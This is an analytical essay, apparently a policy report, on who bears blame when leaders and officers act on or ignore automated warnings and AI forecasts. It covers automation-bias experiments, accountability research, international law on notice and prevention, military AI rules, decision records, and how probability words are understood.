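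One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

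Her other main case is an Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them. But regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

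A missile warning officer is in a similar position. The officer has a few minutes to decide, relies on a screen that someone else designed, and is formally responsible for a judgment that the system has mostly made already. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that such systems may also weaken a military user's own sense of responsibility. An operator could therefore feel less responsible and still receive all the blame.

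Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes but argues that they received more blame than their control over the system justified. This claim is hard to test without a measure of how much blame they deserved. She also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is.

Elish herself offers the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. Elish concludes that the operator is most at risk of being blamed straight after a well-publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation and nobody has examined the software.

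Experiments have found mixed results on whether people blame machines less than humans. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews studies of car crashes. One found that people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human had both made mistakes, but another found that people blamed automated drivers more. The difference seems small when the machine is an adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people shifted slightly more responsibility from the decision maker to a human adviser than to an AI, with average scores of 37.5 and 35.

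The military cases fit Elish's theory poorly. Investigators recommended no punishment for the captain of the Vincennes and named no Patriot operator. In 1980 some of the blame went to a chip, and after Minab some went to the use of AI. Petrov's case fits best, because he was reprimanded over the logbook, but even then the official panel blamed the technicians.

These cases may be better described as institutions placing blame where it harms them least. An airline or a power company can blame an employee and go on selling its product. A navy that punishes a captain admits that it trained him badly, so it is more convenient to blame a faulty chip or a confusing situation. Elish's theory is still a useful warning about the first days after an accident, but it does not reliably predict whom an armed force will blame.

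### The leader's private threshold

Leaders decide before anyone blames them, so their expectations matter more than the eventual verdict. The cost-loss rule compares the cost of acting with the harm it would avert for the public. A leader may privately make a different comparison. Let F be the blame the leader expects for acting on a false alarm, and M the blame for ignoring a true one. If the probability of attack is p, acting brings an average blame of (1 − p) × F and waiting brings p × M. Acting is safer for the leader when

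p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Suppose F is 4 and M is 1. The leader's threshold for acting is then an 80 percent chance of war, while acting may serve the public interest at 5 percent, as it did for the envoy. If an alarm puts the chance of war at 14 percent, sending the envoy brings an average blame of 3.44 and waiting brings 0.14. A leader who cares only about blame will wait, although the mission is well worth its cost.

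These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured F or M for a real leader. Both also depend on the action. Sending an envoy over a false alarm embarrasses a minister only slightly, while a needless mobilisation like Israel's in the spring of 1973 can damage a chief of staff's reputation. The leader's private threshold would match a public threshold of 5 percent only if the leader expected 19 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm. If the ratio were higher, the leader would act on weaker warnings, which is dangerous when the action is an attack.

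The calculation gets worse if successful prevention looks like a false alarm. Suppose a leader is certain that war will come unless it is stopped, and a troop deployment has a 25 percent chance of stopping it. The public sees every deployment followed by peace as a panic, and gives the leader 4 units of blame for it. Deploying the troops then brings 1 unit of blame on average, the same as doing nothing, even assuming that nobody blames the leader for a deployment that fails.

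People lower in the chain may have the opposite incentive. An analyst faces little blame for a false alarm but could lose their career for missing a surprise attack. With F at 1 and M at 9, the analyst's threshold is 10 percent. If the minister's threshold is 80 percent, the analyst will send up many warnings that the minister has a personal incentive to set aside. KGB officers in London protected themselves this way when they reported lit windows as warning signs they did not themselves believe.

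### Whether voters reward prevention

Elections can also affect the leader's threshold. A government that fails to prevent a disaster can still earn voters' gratitude by helping the victims, which offsets some of the blame. If F is 1 and M is 4, the threshold is 20 percent. If credit for relief reduced M to 1, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found evidence that voters in American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

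*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the view of many researchers that voters do not care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also considered imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

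Favouring prevention in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82 percent) that legislatures put to them in general elections. The approval rate for legislature-referred referendums on all subjects was 75 percent. However, 11 is a small number, and some of the disaster prevention votes followed a recent disaster.

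Both findings may be right, because the survey told people what the governor had done, whereas most voters never hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A leader who believed this would expect little credit for prevention, so would not publicize it, and would therefore receive little credit.

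Publicity is a plausible remedy in the case of floods, but it works less well for war, because much diplomacy is secret and the people it saves usually vote in other countries. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with warnings of conflict.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

Blame can push leaders away from the public interest, but expecting to have to explain a decision can also make people check the machine. *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that shows why people need to check. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

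The aid failed to announce 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the 6 on average, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges, missed 0.2. On another 6 occasions the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it every time. But the aid also helped, because students who had it handled more of the 100 events correctly than those who didn't. The best result would have come from using the aid and checking it.

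Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability would make people check automated systems. Participants who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other goals did not reduce these errors. An air defence crew whose commander asks only how fast it reacted may therefore check its warning system no more than a crew that answers to nobody.

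In a later experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who had to account for their performance.

Professionals have been harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would have to justify what they did. This instruction made no significant difference, perhaps because airline pilots are already used to being responsible for passengers. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had received it, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and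 to check.

Reminding people of their responsibility does not always make them check a machine's output more carefully. In an experiment with software for selecting job applicants, people who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but people who were told about their own responsibility did not. Officers at a warning centre would probably check more carefully if the centre showed them past false alarms and misses as well as telling them that they will answer for the result.

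Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, notes that accountability can weaken some biases and strengthen others. It helps if an officer can improve the decision by thinking harder and the people judging it want an accurate answer. If the officer already knows which answer they prefer, the easiest response is to give it.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

A forum can hold people to account for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Many psychologists have favoured process accountability, because people who answer only for results may become anxious, defend failing projects and think less carefully.

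*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of holding political forecasters accountable. About 1,850 volunteers spent ten months estimating the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test or further Russian annexation in Ukraine, from a set of 137 questions. The researchers gave all the volunteers the same training, then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on method, or on both. Half of the method score was based on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half on how useful other forecasters found the person's reasoning.

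The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. A person who gives an event a 75 percent chance scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125, if it happens.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often their written reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
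|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did best, and their lead grew over the ten months. The gap was modest, roughly the difference between always giving a 63 percent chance to the answer that turned out to be correct on a yes-or-no question and always giving it 59 percent. People held accountable for their method wrote more persuasive explanations, which matters in an intelligence service where one analyst has to convince another.

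In a separate comparison, forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, while those who were not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This gap is much larger but less certain, since the two groups were not well matched, as Chang and colleagues caution.

These forecasters learned the outcome of a question about three times a month, so good and bad luck mostly cancelled out over 137 questions. For the same reason, outcomes are a fair way to judge a research group that publishes hundreds of conflict forecasts a year. But a minister may face only one serious warning of war in a term, and judging the minister by the result would be as unfair as it was to the unlucky base commander. For rare decisions, the forum has little choice but to examine what the leader knew, asked and weighed.

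### Defensive decisions

The main objection to this is that people who expect to be judged make decisions they can defend, which may not be the best ones. Chang and colleagues describe conformity as a prudent strategy under process accountability, because someone who followed the approved method can say so after a failure. Ozer and colleagues quote the legal scholar Surden, who imagines a judge releasing a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits a crime, the score is on record for everyone to see, so it is safer for the judge to adopt the recommendation.

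Surveys by Ozer and colleagues suggest that following the recommendation would not save the judge from blame. But judges may still follow it defensively if they believe it will protect them, as Albright suspected of those who followed lenient bail recommendations. Ozer and colleagues also cite a school therapist who told The New Yorker that they would be unlikely to contradict an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of possible liability.

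Defensive use can also waste the advantage of a good machine. If following standard care always protects doctors from liability, their safest use of an AI is to confirm what they already planned to do, as legal scholars argue in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Doctors would then ignore an AI that outperforms them whenever it disagreed with them. A foreign ministry could similarly cite forecasts only when they match the embassy's view, and so learn nothing from a warning about a country that everyone thought was safe.

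The second reading of the scan may catch some errors, but it also impresses jurors, so it is hard to separate diligence from self-protection. A hospital that adopted it purely for legal reasons would use radiologists' time on every scan to win a few lawsuits. A missile warning crew that had to finish the first reading in six minutes could not do a second.

Officers who fear blame may decide defensively, which is a strong argument against punishing only one kind of mistake. If every missed attack leads to an inquiry but needless alerts do not, officers will sound too many alarms. They will sound too few if only false alarms end careers. A forum can reduce the pressure to decide defensively by protecting people who override or follow the machine for reasons they recorded at the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's results suggest that the forum should ask about accuracy and overall performance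 instead of checking whether the officer completed each step.

Written reasons can be defensive too. A minister's lawyer can draft a paragraph that would justify either following or ignoring a warning, and the forum can seldom detect this from a single file. It is more likely to do so if it compares many decisions, including those that no conflict followed. A minister who demanded more evidence when the risk of war was 10 percent in one country, and again when it was 60 percent in another, would find it harder to explain both decisions.

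## What the law and official inquiries expect of someone who was warned

Lawyers have long held that people can be responsible for what they should have known as well as for what they knew. A minister who never opened a forecast may therefore be responsible even if they truthfully tell an inquiry that they did not know. A person has "notice" when they have enough information to create a duty to act or at least find out more, even if they are not certain that harm is coming.

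No international court appears to have ruled on whether a probability calculated by a computer counts as notice. The existing standards come from cases about field reports, drunken soldiers and a government's ties to a foreign army, so applying them to a forecast requires some argument.

### Genocide and the "serious risk"

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. In a case Bosnia brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice decided in 2007 that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been an accomplice to it. But the judges found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide (Gattini, 2007, *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*).

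Complicity and the duty to prevent required different levels of knowledge. Bosnia could not prove that anyone had told Serbia's leaders of the decision to kill the men, so the charge of complicity failed. The duty to prevent required only that the leaders be aware of a serious risk. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), they could hardly have been unaware of it once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the enclave. The full judgment dates the duty from the moment a state learns, or should normally have learned, of the risk.

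A state must use all means reasonably available to it to try to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. The more influence it has, the more it must do. Serbia had closer military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs than any other country did, and the judges found that it had done nothing.

On this reasoning, a machine's probability could count as notice, because notice depends on how serious the risk was, not on who or what calculated it. The judges set no numerical threshold for "serious". But a forecast of deaths would rarely be enough by itself, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a predicted death toll is not evidence of intent. A court would want other evidence, such as earlier killings of the same group, which Raymond's lab had documented before El Fasher fell.

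Failing to read a forecast dashboard would be a poor excuse, because the duty belongs to the state. If a desk officer saw the forecast, the foreign ministry had it, even if the minister never read it. What a state "should normally" have learned presumably also depends on what governments normally monitor, so the excuse gets weaker as more governments subscribe to forecasts.

However, a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If ten governments each ignore an accurate warning of a 10 percent risk, on average nine of them will not have breached the duty.

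Serbia also paid no compensation, because the judges saw no evidence that its failure to act had led to the genocide, as Law Times explains. Failures of prevention will nearly always raise this problem, because it is hard to prove that an envoy or a threat would have worked. The Dutch Supreme Court avoided it in 2019 in a case about Dutch peacekeepers who had helped to send about 350 men out of their compound near Srebrenica, although the men were in obvious danger. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of survival if the peacekeepers had let them stay, and it held the Dutch state liable for 10 percent of the families' losses. The same method would suit a missed warning, where the harm is also the loss of a chance.

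Sometimes no court can hear the case. Sudan accused the UAE of complicity in genocide in Darfur, but the International Court of Justice dropped the case in May 2025 because the UAE had opted out of the court's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention.

### Commanders and the crimes of their troops

Superiors can be criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies this to superiors who knew, or who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing a crime or was about to.

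In 2001 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that reports of violent or unstable soldiers, or of soldiers drinking before a mission, could be enough to put a commander on notice. The reports only had to be available to the commander, who need not have read them.

In 2008 appeal judges considered how great a risk a commander must know of before he is on notice. General Pavle Strugar's forces had shelled the old town of Dubrovnik, and the trial judges thought the risk he knew of beforehand had been too small. The appeal judges disagreed and held that information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient.

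A forecast about a particular unit could pass this test. Suppose software trained on complaints and past incidents gives one battalion a 14 percent chance of killing civilians on its next deployment, compared with 1 percent for the others. A commander who sees this forecast has good reason to ask questions, and one who leaves it unopened is in no better position. A forecast of violence in the whole district is much weaker notice, because the killers might belong to the other side.

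The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors such as ministers. Commanders are liable if they "should have known" about the crimes, which judges at an early stage of the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read as an active duty to find out. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. A 14 percent chance is hardly a clear indication, and ministers can't consciously disregard a forecast they don't know about. A minister who merely failed to check the forecasts would probably not be liable, so the civilian standard gives ministers a reason not to look. One who ordered staff to keep the forecasts away might still be liable.

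Besides notice, a prosecutor must prove that the superior had effective control over the killers and failed to take reasonable measures. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done about his troops while he was in another country.

### Before an attack, and in the path of one

Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

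Someone still has to verify a machine's recommendation to strike, and a notice that the data are out of date is a reason to doubt it. The commanders who bypassed such notices before the strike on the school in Minab would find it hard to argue that they had done everything feasible. Failing to read the notices would be no better a defense, since reading them is an easy precaution to take.

Even so, when one agency acts on another's false information, sometimes no one is held criminally responsible. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases did not show the embassy at its current address. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given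 them false information. It did not recommend charging the aircrew either. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

When a government fails to protect its own people from an attack, human rights law may apply. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life. In 2017 it found that Russia had failed this test before the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. Officials had known for several days that militants planned to attack a school in the area around 1 September.

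The Israeli SIM cards that Hamas activated before 7 October 2023 were much weaker notice than this, because they gave no target or plan. Israel is not under that court's authority, but by its standard the cards alone would probably not have required a full mobilisation. Together with the other signs, they were a good reason to find out more that night.

### A 14 percent chance of mass killing

A hypothetical case shows how much these rules differ. A foreign ministry subscribes to a model that gives a district in a neighbouring country a 14 percent chance of mass killing within three months, compared with the usual 0.2 percent for a district. The ministry's government supplies most of the neighbouring army's weapons. The foreign minister does nothing, and the army kills 3,000 members of one ethnic group.

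| Rule | Who could answer for it | What an accuser would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent genocide | The minister's state | The army intended to destroy the group; the state knew or should have known of a serious risk; it had influence and manifestly failed to use it |
| Command responsibility | The army's own superiors | They controlled the killers, had the required knowledge and failed to take reasonable measures |
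| Precautions in attack | Nobody in the ministry, which planned no attack | Not applicable unless the government used force because of the forecast |
| Duty to protect life | Normally the state where the killing took place | Its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk |

The genocide rule comes closest to covering the minister's case. A risk 70 times the usual level is serious in any ordinary sense, and threatening to stop the arms deliveries would have been an easy first step. But the defendant would be the state, not the minister, and the hardest thing to prove would be the army's intent, which the model's forecast did not cover.

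The rule on precautions would matter only if the minister's government had responded by bombing the army's barracks. A 14 percent chance is a good reason to send an envoy, but the government could not use it to verify anything about the barracks. Ignoring a warning can therefore be unlawful even when the probability is far too low to justify an attack.

If nobody had died, none of these rules would have required the minister to explain the decision, even though it would have been just as careless.

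### Inquiries and the people they left out

The law rarely holds ministers responsible for failing to act, so that task often falls to an official inquiry. Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, led the commission that examined why Israel failed to foresee the attack of October 1973. In April 1974 it recommended removing the chief of staff, Elazar, and the head of military intelligence, Zeira. It also recommended removing several other officers from intelligence work, including the one who had held back Siman-Tov's report.

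The commission cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reasoning that a reasonable minister did not have to order more precautions than his generals advised. It left others to judge the political responsibility of Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir. Elazar protested that Dayan had heard the same intelligence as he had. His objection had some merit, though a chief of staff has a more direct duty to keep the army ready. The public was less forgiving. Meir resigned within two weeks, amid protests, and Dayan had no place in the next cabinet.

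Under Agranat's standard, a minister is fairly safe from blame as long as no adviser recommends action. A forecast sent directly to the minister would weaken this defence, because the minister could no longer claim to have depended on the generals for the warning.

The UN's 1999 inquiry into the Rwandan genocide, which killed about 800,000 people, examined a warning that reached UN headquarters three months before the killing began in April 1994. That January, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, cabled New York that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize a weapons store but admitted that it might be a trap. Officials in New York told him that a raid exceeded his mandate and instructed him to inform Rwanda's president.

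Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, led the inquiry. Its members found it incomprehensible that officials had not done more to follow up the informant's claims. They thought a warning this grave needed investigation even though it was uncertain, much as the appeal judges later reasoned in Strugar's case. They divided responsibility among the Secretary-General at the time, his staff, the Security Council, the peacekeeping mission and the member states. Kofi Annan, who had run the peacekeeping department in 1994, was Secretary-General by 1999 and had commissioned the inquiry. He accepted its findings and expressed remorse, but nobody appears to have lost a post as a result.

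During the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, in 2009, UN staff compiled casualty figures and attributed most of the deaths to government shelling. Senior officials published little of this, partly because they doubted the figures were verified and partly because they feared losing access for aid. In 2012 an internal review led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official, called the UN's response a systemic failure. It found that senior staff in the capital had not seen preventing the killing of civilians as their responsibility. The UN blacked out parts of the published review and responded by introducing new procedures rather than starting a disciplinary process.

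Neither UN inquiry could punish anyone. UN officials have immunity from national courts for their official acts, and no institution can discipline the governments on the Security Council for how they vote.

### Current rules on military AI

Governments have written newer rules for machines, though mostly for weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to covering warnings. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls for training so that people who use military AI understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and creates no forum where a government would have to explain a failure.

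The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon in a letter to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing or reduce human judgment (Gallego, 2026). No replacement for the directive appears to have been published by early December.

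Trump's memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It orders training in the limitations of AI but does not mention automation bias. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is broader. It places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", but leaves unclear which of these people must answer.

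The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should also count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive would cover some targeting tools but not a monthly forecast of violence.

Congress may go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It draws largely on a bill by Reed and Coons, two of the senators who later asked for an investigation of Minab and the Chinese ship. The House committee's version is less specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the Senate bill's path through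 Congress as uncertain, and it does not appear to have become law.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are also unfinished. On 21 November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and others objected and the convention works by consensus. They gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A draft from May 2025 included measures against automation bias. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and a warning system leaves the decision to a person.

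The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs and human overseers who are aware of automation bias, which is much of what a reviewer would want. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A forecast used by an aid ministry would not be excluded, but the logging rule would probably not apply to it either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention conflict forecasting.

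### The records a fair review needs

Every "should have known" standard depends on what information someone had at the time, which is very hard to reconstruct later. A reviewer would first need the model's output from that day, along with the model version and data that produced it, because a retrained model may give a different figure for the same month.

The reviewer would also need to know what the recipient saw, because a 14 percent forecast can easily become "elevated risk" by the time it reaches a minister's briefing. A record of who opened the forecast, and when, would show whether the dashboard went unread. Officials might avoid opening the forecast if they knew this was recorded, so a ministry could require a named officer to acknowledge each alarm within a day.

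Before anyone knows the outcome, the decision maker should record the reason for following or overriding the warning. Two sentences may be enough, such as "The embassy reports that the militia has withdrawn. We will review this decision on Friday." Dissent should go in the same file, with a name and a time, where decision makers will see it. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was not kept where they would see it.

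Secrecy is a serious objection, since a record of what a government knew can reveal how it knew. Inspectors with security clearance can read such files in private, and a parliament can learn, without seeing the sources, how many alarms there were and whether someone gave a reason for each decision. After the delays over the Minab report, leaving the only copy of the record with the command under review would be a mistake. An inspector outside the chain of command should receive a second copy as soon as the record is made.

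Speed matters most for sensor alarms, so an officer in Petrov's position should not have to fill in a logbook during one. The equipment can record the screens and voices, and the crew can add their reasons within a few hours. By then they will know how the alarm ended and may remember being more confident than they were. For routine alerts, an automatic log is enough, because nobody would carefully write or read several explanations a day.

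Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent, because officials who fear blame may not write down their real doubts. Aviation authorities restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations so that pilots, who might have a similar fear, will speak freely. A government could protect an officer's honest doubts in the same way and still leave the decision itself open to judgment. But if the protection also covered a minister's reasons, Parliament could no longer question the minister about them.

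## What leaders understand from words, numbers and ranges

A record of the briefing a minister read does not show what the minister took it to mean. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes how American intelligence officers discovered this problem in 1951, when he sat on the board that approved the government's main intelligence estimates. In March, one of these estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds.

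Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what probability they had meant. One said about 20 percent, another 80 percent, and the rest something in between. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed.

"Serious possibility" is a verbal probability, a phrase that stands for a range of chances. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to define such phrases precisely. They first attached odds to 11 expressions, then cut the list to five because they decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

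Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. He gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

### The official scales

Kent's side eventually won, at least in the written rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to choose from a fixed list of terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments dealt with training and complaints and did not change the list. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British scale.

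| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
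| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, which suits analysts who think in round numbers, but a forecasting model may produce 22 percent, which has no British term until someone rounds it up or down. Exactly 20 percent fits two terms on the American scale. The British list also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban.

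A bigger problem is that many useful warnings of war fall near the bottom of both scales. In the hypothetical case of the foreign minister, an American analyst would have to call the 14 percent chance of mass killing "very unlikely", and a British one "highly unlikely". Both terms are correct, but a minister who reads either will probably turn to the next item, even if the risk is high enough to justify sending an envoy.

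*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that people pick up implicit advice from verbal probabilities more readily than the probability itself, and that the reverse is true of numbers. "Very unlikely" therefore sounds like a recommendation to do nothing, even if the analyst meant only to describe the odds.

It is also unclear how often analysts use the official scale. A former US analyst estimates in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* (The Cipher Brief) that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used it. The article proposes four broad bands instead of seven to make the scale easier for analysts to use. Broader bands might suit judgments about a foreign leader's intentions, but they would discard even more of the information in a computed forecast.

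### Putting the number beside the word

An official scale helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind.

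Wintle's team then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, their range shared 10 percentage points with the official range of 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges together covered 19 points, so the overlap was 53 percent.

The average overlap was 32 percent for participants who saw only the words and 66 percent for those who saw the official range in brackets after each term. Neither a link to the full table nor a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word produced a clear and substantial improvement. Readers were least consistent about "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", the terms that warnings of rare events would use most often.

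The improvement comes partly from copying, since anyone who sees "5–20%" can repeat it. But participants who saw the range still often gave a different one. Perhaps they thought the writers meant something more specific than the official range, or did not believe them.

Wintle and colleagues were following up a study by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from international climate reports. In that study, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 40 percent of the time on average when the numbers were in the text, and 27 percent when readers had only a link to the table. Those readers opened the link about one time in eight. A busy minister is unlikely to check more often, so a glossary at the back of a briefing will not help much.

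It also helps to define probability terms by the numbers people already associate with them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) tested scales built this way, and readers understood them better than the official American and British scales of the time. But such scales cannot make everyone read a word the same way.

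Another option is to replace the words with numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested NATO's scale on 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone. They also helped readers tell low probabilities from high ones.

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* makes a good argument for leaving out words such as "likely" and giving only a numerical range. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines "likely", so it is the same whether the analyst believes the probability is 60 percent or has no view more exact than the whole band. If the analyst writes only "60 to 70 percent", the range can show how uncertain the analyst is about that judgment.

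Words can also exaggerate or hide disagreement. On the American scale, an analyst who thinks an attack has a 40 percent chance would write "unlikely" and one who thinks it has a 60 percent chance would write "likely", so they would sound like opposites. Two analysts at 56 and 79 percent are further apart, but both would write "likely", and the minister would think they agreed.

### Two estimates of 50 percent

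A probability describes how likely an event is. Confidence describes how good the evidence for that probability is, and how easily new evidence could change it.

Suppose analysts estimate a 50 percent chance that each of two towns will be attacked this week. They know the situation at the first town well. The militia outside it has enough ammunition to attack, its commander has attacked after about half of his past ultimatums, and he usually decides on the morning itself. Another report about his supplies would barely change the estimate.

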